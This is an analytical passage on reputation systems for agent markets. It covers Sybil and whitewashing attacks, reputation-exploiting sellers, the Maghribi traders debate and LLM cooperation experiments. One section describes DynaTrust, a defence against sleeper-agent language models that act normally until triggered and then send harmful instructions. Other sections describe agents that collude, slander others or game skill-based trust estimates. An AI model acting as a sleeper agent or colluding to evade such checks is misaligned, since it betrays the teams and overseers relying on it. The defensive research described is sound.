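A scoring rule can pass Cheng and Friedman's test and still leave room for abuse. Under a *maximum-flow* rule, a subject's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the agent doing the scoring, through links whose capacity depends on past work. Suppose X has done 5 units of good work for A, then claims that each of its ten Sybil identities has done a great deal of work for X. The link from A to X limits each identity's score to 5, so no Sybil identity scores higher than X, which is enough to pass the test. But if A is willing to do 5 units of work for X and for each of the ten Sybil identities, X gets 55 units in return for 5.

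Stannat and colleagues therefore use a stricter test, which compares the total gain of all the attacker's identities with what the attacker contributed. The maximum-flow rule fails this test. Limiting scores isn't enough either. Personalised PageRank, which resembles EigenTrust with a single founder, never gives a score above 1, but an attacker with one extra identity can still extract unlimited work by having its two identities praise each other heavily.

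A should therefore set one limit for everything it extends through X, which caps the total at 5 however many names X creates. It should also make each new name go through the newcomer period separately, so that if the period costs 12, ten names cost 120. Both defences work better when members notice which names belong together, for example because the names registered on the same day, share a bank account or trade mostly with one another.

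### Behaving well and then turning

An agent can also earn a good record honestly and then exploit it. Suppose a seller has four good dealings with each of five members, then cheats each of them once. The seller's pooled estimate is 0.95 after the 20 good dealings and still 21/27, or 0.78, after the five bad ones.

With the forgetting factor described earlier set at 0.8 per dealing, the estimate drops to 0.38. The 20 good dealings have a combined weight of only 1.62, while the five bad ones weigh 3.36, so the calculation is 2.62/6.98. This works only if members share their records. A member that applied the same factor to only its own four good dealings and one bad one would have an estimate of 0.63.

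Forgetting lets the seller recover quickly. Five more good dealings would bring the estimate back to 0.70, and the seller could cheat everyone again. The members can slow this recovery by giving bad dealings more weight than good ones. If one bad dealing counts as ten and old dealings keep their full weight, 20 good and 5 bad dealings give an estimate of 21/72, or 0.29. The seller would then need 98 more good dealings to reach 0.70. This penalizes honest sellers whose deliveries go wrong through no fault of their own, and it gives sellers with bad records more reason to start again under a new name.

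*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a penalty to defend teams of language-model agents against *sleeper agents*, which behave normally until something triggers an attack. A small model first screens each instruction one agent sends another and lets through those that are clearly safe. A jury of trusted agents with relevant expertise votes on whether each remaining instruction is harmful, and DynaTrust weights each vote by the juror's trust score and stated confidence.

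The verdict then changes the sender's trust score, which comes from a version of the Beta model that weights unsafe instructions far more than safe ones. If the score falls below 0.3, DynaTrust cuts the agent off and starts a new one with the same role but none of the old one's memory.

The researchers tested DynaTrust on programming tasks, using four frameworks for building agent teams and five language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They mixed five ordinary tasks with every malicious trigger. DynaTrust stopped an average of 92.4% of the attacks, compared with 48.7% for AgentShield, an existing defence that judges each interaction separately. These figures exclude attacks that the underlying models refused by themselves, which were about 7% of the total. The researchers also tried cutting off an agent after a single failed check:

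| Defence | Attacks stopped | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 85.4% |
| Cut off after one failed check | 94.8% | 15.3% | 66.5% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 2.2% | 84.9% |

Zero tolerance stopped slightly more attacks, but it prevented teams from completing more than a fifth of the work they could otherwise have done. Tolerating an isolated failure, as DynaTrust does, seems like a good tradeoff here.

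It is less clear how much the agents' histories contributed. In a test without the changing trust scores, the screening and the jury still stopped about 80% of attacks on average. Adding the histories raised that by about 12 percentage points and cut false alarms from nearly 7% to about 2%. That gain is worthwhile, but most of the protection came from inspecting instructions before anyone acted on them, and a buyer usually can't inspect a parcel before the seller sends it.

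The histories were also slow to expose a sleeper agent. In a test with 20 attacks spread over 100 turns, the agent's score fell after each early attack and partly recovered before the next. DynaTrust didn't cut the agent off until turn 69. A team can tolerate this delay if its jury blocks the attacks in the meantime, but a market without a jury would suffer the losses.

Each agent in DynaTrust also starts with a perfect trust score of 1.0. That may suit a team whose owner chose all the agents, but in an open market it would encourage whitewashing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that colluding agents could approve one another's instructions if they dominated the jury for a subject.

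No method based on past conduct can prevent the first betrayal by an agent with a perfect record. Members may notice a warning sign shortly beforehand, such as a change of owner or software, or a sudden request for a much larger order than usual. Honest businesses do the same things when they grow or upgrade their software, so these signs are reasons to check but not evidence of bad intent.

### Carrying trust from easy work to harder work

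A subject can also switch to a different kind of work when it starts to misbehave. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 agents doing five kinds of work. Some earned a good reputation by writing code, then used it to get security reviews, which they did badly. When a single EigenTrust score covered all five kinds of work, the attack success rate was 37.6%, even though the calculation started from honest agents. Picking reviewers at random gave 21.8%, so using the single score was worse than using no reputation system. A separate score for each kind of work lowered the rate to 21.6%, about the same as random selection.

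The researchers' own system, MG-EigenTrust, lowered the success rate to 2.9%. It lets related kinds of work influence one another's scores, and it takes a deposit from agents caught providing bad service. Most of the reduction came from the deposits, since the rate was 33.3% without them. The simulation assumed that the system could prove every case of bad service in the new kind of work. When it could prove only a quarter of cases, the rate was still fairly low, at 8.7%. But the system had a false-positive rate of 55%, which the researchers say makes it unready for real use.

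Since separate scores leave little evidence behind each one, a member that has never seen an agent handle payments might reasonably take some account of how it splits bills. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied when such borrowing helps and how an attacker can exploit it. Their estimate for an agent on a particular skill is:

estimate = (successes on the skill + β × successes on related skills) / (attempts at the skill + β × attempts at related skills)

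With β set at 0.1, ten attempts at a related skill count as much as one at the skill itself. Borrowing evidence from related skills helped in a simulation where agents differed widely, agents good at one skill tended to be good at related ones, and each agent had tried each skill only once. On a scale where 1 is perfect competence, the chosen agent fell short of the best available by an average of 0.107 with borrowing and 0.176 without it.

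The researchers tested the attack using published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps and a program checks the outcome. The agents ran on models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. The best agent for phone tasks was not the best for payments, so choosing agents by skill made sense. Agents that were good at taking notes also tended to be good at phone tasks (correlation 0.86).

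The attacker had a perfect record at note-taking and no record at phone tasks. With nothing else in the formula, its phone estimate was simply its note-taking score:

(0 + 0.1 × 1) / (0 + 0.1 × 1) = 1

One successful note was enough for the attacker to outrank every honest agent and receive the phone tasks. It could not do these tasks, so the shortfall rose from 0 to 0.94. The result was the same whether the attacker split 24 notes between several identities or returned under a new name with eight.

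Xia and Wang tested four defences:

| Defence | Shortfall | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow only between skills that go together in the data | 0.94 | Note-taking and phone skills really do go together among honest agents |
| Cap the amount of borrowed evidence | 0.94 | A small amount still decides the estimate if there is no other evidence |
| Flag agents with perfect records elsewhere and none on the target skill | 0.94 | It identified every attacker correctly, but the system still gave them the work |
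| Borrow nothing until the agent has tried the target skill | 0 | The attacker has no estimate to exploit |

Limiting how many notes an attacker can submit fails for the same reason as the cap. The number of notes and β both cancel out of the formula.

The cancellation happens partly because this formula has no imaginary dealings to represent ignorance. If Xia and Wang had used the Beta model, one borrowed success with a weight of 0.1 would have raised the attacker's estimate only from 0.50 to 0.52. A cap would then have some effect, because if borrowed evidence could count for no more than two dealings, the attacker's estimate could never exceed 0.75, while an honest agent with 22 successes in 24 phone tasks would have 0.88. They did not test the Beta model with a cap, which seems more promising than the cap's failure with this formula suggests.

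An attacker can also get around a requirement for direct evidence by attempting one phone task and failing it, which makes it eligible to borrow again. It then needs enough successful notes to outweigh the failure. With 64, its estimate is 6.4/7.4, or 0.86, and it wins the phone tasks again. Xia and Wang found that an attacker with two or more failures did not succeed with up to 64 notes. By their formula, two failures and 128 notes also give 0.86, so the attack requires more notes but remains possible.

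An attacker might also get a high estimate by luck, because one success at a phone task gives an estimate of 1 under Xia and Wang's formula, even without any borrowing. An agent that succeeds one time in five could register ten names, attempt one task under each, and have an 89% chance of at least one perfect record. Members should therefore ask for several direct dealings before they trust an agent with a new kind of work, and should count its failures under every name they can link to it.

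These results apply to work that a program can check. If members had to rely on ratings of an agent's translations or advice, the attacker could also try to corrupt the direct evidence the defence needs.

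## Acting on the pooled estimate

After member A counted B's and C's reports at half weight, its estimate for the seller fell from 0.67 to 0.46. A needs more than either estimate to decide whether to buy, because the decision also depends on how much A could gain or lose.

Suppose a good dealing is worth G to A and a bad one costs it L. If the seller behaves well with probability p, A's average gain is pG and its average loss is (1 − p)L. A should buy only if the gain is larger, which means:

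p > L / (G + L)

For example, the seller wants £180 in advance for a tablet that A values at £300. A gains £120 if the tablet arrives and loses £180 if it doesn't, so its threshold is 180/300, or 0.60. On its own evidence, A should buy, with an expected gain of £20, but on the pooled evidence it should refuse, because buying would lose it £42.50 on average.

The reports matter here because they change A's decision. If A had valued the tablet at £900, its threshold would have been 0.20, and it would have bought the tablet with or without the reports.

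The formula assumes that A gains nothing if it refuses. If another seller offered A an expected gain of £30, the pooled estimate for the first seller would have to exceed 0.70 for A to choose it. A should also give a loss it can't afford more weight than the amount of money lost.

### One estimate and several thresholds

Suppose two other members share A's estimate of 0.46 and could buy the same tablet for £180. One needs it for a job tomorrow and values it at £600, so its threshold is 0.30. The other would resell it for £200, so its threshold is 0.90. The first should buy, with an expected gain of £95, and the second should refuse, because it would lose about £88 on average.

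If A told the others to avoid the seller without sharing its evidence, the member with the urgent job might miss a good purchase, and the reseller might make a bad one if that member called the seller acceptable. Members should therefore share their evidence and let each member set its own threshold, because voting on a single blacklist imposes one threshold on everybody.

### When half the suspects are innocent

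A group may still want to identify bad subjects, for example to decide which ones to investigate or exclude. Suppose it deals with 1,000 subjects, of which 50 are bad, and its test flags 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. On average, the test flags 47.5 bad subjects and 47.5 good ones (5% of 950), so a flagged subject is as likely to be good as bad.

This happens because good subjects outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1, which exactly cancels the test being 19 times as likely to flag a bad subject as a good one. If bad subjects were rarer, most flagged subjects would be good, like the refused questioners in the earlier example. If half of all subjects were bad, 95% of flagged subjects would be bad. A group therefore needs a rough idea of how common bad subjects are to judge how seriously to take a flag.

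A second test with the same error rates would flag about 45 of the guilty subjects again but only two or three of the innocent ones, if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. New dealings are better evidence for this second test than the same records run through another program, which would probably repeat mistakes such as flagging an honest seller with an unlucky history.

Even a bad subject may be worth dealing with. Suppose bad subjects behave well 70% of the time and good ones 95%. If a flagged subject is equally likely to be good or bad, it behaves well 82.5% of the time on average. A could still buy its tablet from a flagged subject, although the reseller should not.

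Excluding a subject permanently requires more certainty than buying from it cautiously. If a response prevents harm H when the subject is bad and does harm D when it is honest, the group should use it only if the probability that the subject is bad exceeds D / (D + H). Suppose permanent exclusion would save the members £100 if the subject were bad and cost it £900 in lost business if it were honest. The probability would have to exceed 0.90, so one flag is not enough but two independent flags are. For a milder response that saved £80 and cost an honest subject £20, the probability would only have to exceed 0.20.

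For a single purchase, A could pay £10 for *escrow*, in which a third party holds the £180 until the tablet arrives. A's gain from a good dealing falls to £110. If the tablet never arrives, A gets the £180 back but loses the fee and perhaps £10 worth of time. Its best choice now depends on its estimate as follows:

| A's estimate | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | Refuse |
| 0.15 to 0.94 | Buy through escrow |
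| Above 0.94 | Pay in advance |

At an estimate of 0.46, A can expect to gain about £40 from a seller it would otherwise have refused. Escrow was also the better choice at A's original estimate of 0.67. But A must trust the third party, and escrow offers little protection against a fault that appears months later.

The members may also be tempted to ignore the £900 that exclusion costs an honest seller, because they don't pay it. This is one reason to let subjects appeal. If appeals cleared 80% of the innocent subjects and 10% of the guilty ones, about 43 guilty subjects and 9 or 10 innocent ones would remain flagged, and the innocent share of flagged subjects would fall from half to 18%.

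The subject has to see the complaint for an appeal to work, and somebody other than the member that complained should judge the reply. The order number will usually reveal who complained, so members may have to accept some risk of retaliation.

### How refusal cuts off evidence

When members refuse to deal with a subject, they also stop learning about it. Suppose every member buys only from sellers with an estimate above 0.40. A new seller's estimate starts at 0.50 and falls to 0.33 after one bad dealing. An honest seller that delivers properly 90% of the time therefore has a one in ten chance of losing every member's business after its first sale, and it then has no further dealings that could raise its estimate.

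If five members each relied on their own experience, the chance of this seller losing all five after its first sale to each would be only one in 100,000. Pooling spreads a misleading first impression as efficiently as a true warning. Cairn's strictest filter had this effect in simulation because agents stopped calling the suspects they needed to learn about.

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, try to avoid such stagnation by letting agents revise reputations through gossip as well as direct encounters. This helps an agent that has stopped dealing with a subject, but only while some other agent still deals with that subject and has something new to report.

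Another remedy is to let old records expire. If a record loses half its weight every six months, a seller with one bad dealing rises above 0.40 again after just over six months. A seller with 1 good dealing and 19 bad ones has to wait about two years and seven months. It makes sense for the worse record to bring a longer delay, but a patient cheat can wait it out, so members should begin again with a small order or escrow.

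Small tests cost money, and the member that runs one may not be the one that benefits. With A's threshold of 0.60, nobody would buy the tablet from a new seller, because the first buyer would lose £30 on average. But the first dealing has an even chance of being good, which would raise the estimate to 0.67. Each of the other four members could then expect to gain £20 from buying a tablet, or £80 in total. Before the test, their combined expected gain is half of that, £40, so the group expects to come out £10 ahead while the first buyer expects to lose £30. Members could solve this by taking turns or sharing the cost.

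### Refusals that look like misconduct

A subject may also refuse to deal with a member. Suppose a group of sellers keeps its own records, which show that member D pays late. One of these sellers has three good dealings and one bad one in the defenders' pool. It refuses two of D's orders, and D records both refusals as bad dealings. The seller's estimate falls from 0.67 to 0.50, so A stops buying from it. If the sellers then record A's refusal as misconduct, they may stop selling to A. Two groups of honest agents could cut each other off without anybody breaking an agreement.

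Researchers study a similar problem in *indirect reciprocity*, where agents help those that have helped others. In the usual game, a donor can give up some of its own payoff to give a recipient a larger benefit. The simplest rule for updating reputations, *image scoring*, lowers the reputation of any donor that refuses, even if the recipient was a known cheat. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that cooperation under this rule is unstable once agents make errors, such as failing to give help they meant to give. The agent that made the error gets a bad reputation, and so does any agent that then refuses to help it.

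A better rule also considers the recipient's reputation, so an agent can refuse to help a cheat without being judged a cheat itself. Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight rules, the "leading eight", under which cooperation can survive errors. However, *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out that their analysis assumes reputations are public, so everyone always agrees about who is good.

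Agents that judge for themselves may see different dealings or misread the same one. If each of five members independently misreads one dealing in 20, all five will read a given dealing correctly only 77% of the time. If B then refuses to deal with a cheat that C mistakenly thinks is honest, C lowers its opinion of B and may misjudge other agents by how they treat B.

*The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025) calls this the punishment dilemma and cites Hilbe and colleagues' 2018 study of indirect reciprocity with private, noisy and incomplete information. Without gossip, observers can't agree on whether a refusal was exploitation or punishment. In Pires's model, agents that punish cheats end up with reputations close to those of the cheats, which makes punishment ineffective.

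Sharing records reduces this problem because members can see why somebody refused, but members with different stakes can still disagree about whether the refusal was justified. With an estimate of 0.46, for example, A would refuse the tablet and the member with the urgent job would buy it. A simpler rule for a market is to leave refusals out of the counts and treat only broken agreements as bad dealings. Agents would then be free to decline any offer, although the group would have to record unfair discrimination separately to detect it.

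### The Maghribi traders

Jewish traders known as the Maghribis may have run a network of this kind in the eleventh century. They came from North Africa west of Egypt and from Muslim Sicily and Spain, and they sent goods across the Mediterranean for agents to sell. An agent in Palermo could underreport the sale price to a merchant in Old Cairo and keep the difference.

*Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (Greif, 1989) argues that the traders controlled such cheating through a "coalition" whose members employed only one another, passed on news of misconduct, and agreed never to employ an agent who had cheated any of them. *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2008) quotes a further rule from Greif's account. If a known cheat later acted as a merchant, an agent who cheated him did not count as a cheat. Like the better rules in indirect reciprocity,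 this let traders punish a cheat without damaging their own reputations.

Greif also explains why a merchant would shun an agent who had cheated someone else. Suppose an agent can steal £100. If an honest agent expects £80 of future income from other merchants, his employer needs to offer him only another £20 of future income to make theft unprofitable. A known cheat expects nothing from the others, so an employer would have to offer the full £100. Merchants therefore have a selfish reason to join the boycott, because honest agents are cheaper. This works only if replacing an agent costs no more than the difference in pay.

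Historians know about the Maghribis mainly from the Cairo Geniza, a collection of letters and other papers left in a synagogue storeroom in Old Cairo. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that these papers show no such coalition, and that the traders relied heavily on Jewish and Muslim courts to register partnerships and settle disputes. Greif (2012) replies in *The Maghribi traders* that he had always acknowledged the courts' role. He objects that the secondary sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cite for frequent lawsuits about agents contain only four such disputes in Jewish courts and none in a Muslim court.

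Edwards and Ogilvie also disagree with Greif about how closed the Maghribi group was. They give examples of Maghribis who formed partnerships with Muslims or employed them as agents. Greif had already noted that only two of the 97 traders mentioned in one leading merchant's letters were Muslims. He replies that exceptions don't disprove a general pattern.

Edwards and Ogilvie's doubts about the news itself are more relevant to a modern pool. Letters could take months to arrive, and two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Somebody might also profit from a false accusation if the accused trader had to pay compensation before others would deal with him again. The letters contain many complaints about lies and rumours. At least one merchant had ignored a bad report, since he wrote to his partner that he would never have gone into business with him if he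 had listened to what people said.

The longest argument is about Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem. In Greif's account, Abun was accused of embezzling a Maghribi trader's money, and merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that Abun doesn't say in his letter of 1055 whether the accusation concerned trade. They find only one correspondent who had cut him off, and that man resumed business with him within four years. They also think somebody had accused Abun in court.

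Greif answers that the word translated as "court" can mean any hall where people gather. He cites the historian Moshe Gil's view that the money came from the estate of a Maghribi trader from Sicily who had died in Jerusalem. He also quotes another letter in which Abun complains that nobody in the area will go into partnership with him.

Abun also writes in his letter that people first said he owed 100 or 500 dinars, and later 1,000, which he contrasts with "15 or 16". The rumour seems to have grown through repetition, without any new evidence. A signed record of the original debt would have given his correspondents something to check.

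Greif seems right that a trader with a bad name could lose business with people he had not wronged. The surviving cases are much weaker evidence that the whole community acted together. The published version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* accepts that some traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped enforce agreements, but says the web was not exclusive and had no clear membership. It is still a useful precedent for sharing records, but it gives little reason to expect every member to join a boycott.

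### Experiments with language-model agents

Several recent experiments gave language-model agents information about one another's conduct and measured whether they cooperated more. In the three described here, the agents judged one another, and no closed group of trusted defenders kept its own records about outsiders.

In RepuNet, which Ren and colleagues built, each agent stores a written opinion and a score from −1 to 1 for every agent it has met or heard about. After an encounter, an agent updates its opinion of its partner and decides whether to gossip and whether to keep the partner as a contact. The researchers ran groups of 20 agents on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Some agents began with a preference for helping the group and others for helping themselves.

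The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each could earn more by betraying its partner but both did better if they cooperated. In the other two games, they decided whether to join an energy-saving programme and whether to honour investment agreements. The table gives average cooperation over the last five rounds of five runs:

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
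| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added only two to four percentage points once agents kept reputations from their own encounters. In groups of 20, agents may have met often enough to learn most of what they needed directly. Gossip might matter more in a market where agents meet less often, but this experiment doesn't test that. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, so a group that wanted warnings would probably have to ask for them.

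Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, made gossip more important by never letting the same two agents meet twice. A donor chose whether to help a recipient, and the recipient then broadcast a comment on the donor to everybody. In the next round, the agents switched roles and met new partners. Each agent aimed to maximise its own long-term reward, and one version of the game had no fixed end.

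Selfish agents have a reason to help in this version if they care enough about the future. Suppose helping lowers an agent's reward by c now and raises it by b in the next round. An agent that values the next round's rewards at a fraction γ of today's should help when γb is at least c. In one example, the donor loses 1 and the recipient gains 5, so γ has to be at least 0.2. The main experiments set γ to 0.99. Never helping is also a stable outcome, so theory alone doesn't predict that agents will cooperate.

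Without gossip, six of the eight models never helped, and the highest rate of helping was 36%. With gossip, the rates ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. When the researchers reduced γ to 0.1, that DeepSeek model stopped helping, as the theory predicts. GPT-4o mini still helped nearly every time, even though it no longer had a selfish reason to.

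The researchers also added an agent that never helped and never gossiped. The others helped it less as they accumulated experience and complaints. In another test, two colluders refused to help, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders. Both tests are relevant to how a group of defenders might handle a bad subject or a lying member, but the colluders heard all the gossip and could reply to it. A closed group could keep its reports private, but those reports can't motivate an outsider to behave better if it doesn't know about them.

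Zhu and colleagues also replaced the comments with a single digit, 0 or 1. Cooperation fell sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits. Even when the researchers told them that 1 was good and 0 was bad, several models still did worse than they had with full comments.

The results were less encouraging when agents received histories without comments. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate in four games. It tested six models or settings, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. In the reputation condition, agents changed partners every round and saw what each new partner had done in the last three rounds.

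The researchers converted the rewards to a scale on which 0 means that everybody defects and 1 means that everybody cooperates:

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| No help with cooperation | 0.072 |
| Partner's recent history | 0.321 |
| Partner's history and that of its earlier partners | 0.227 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.587 |
| A mediator that agents can let choose for them | 0.695 |
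| Contracts with payments between agents | 0.801 |

The fuller history contained the information an agent would need to tell a betrayal from a justified punishment, but agents scored lower on average with it. The margins of error were about 0.14 for the shorter history and 0.10 for the fuller one, so the difference in scores may be due to chance. Both scores were well below the score for repeated play with the same partner.

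The game supplied accurate histories, so false reports can't explain the low scores. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the agents may have struggled partly because they had no way to agree on how to interpret the histories. The agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. This is another reason for defenders to leave the calculation to ordinary software, which can also compare the estimate with the member's threshold.
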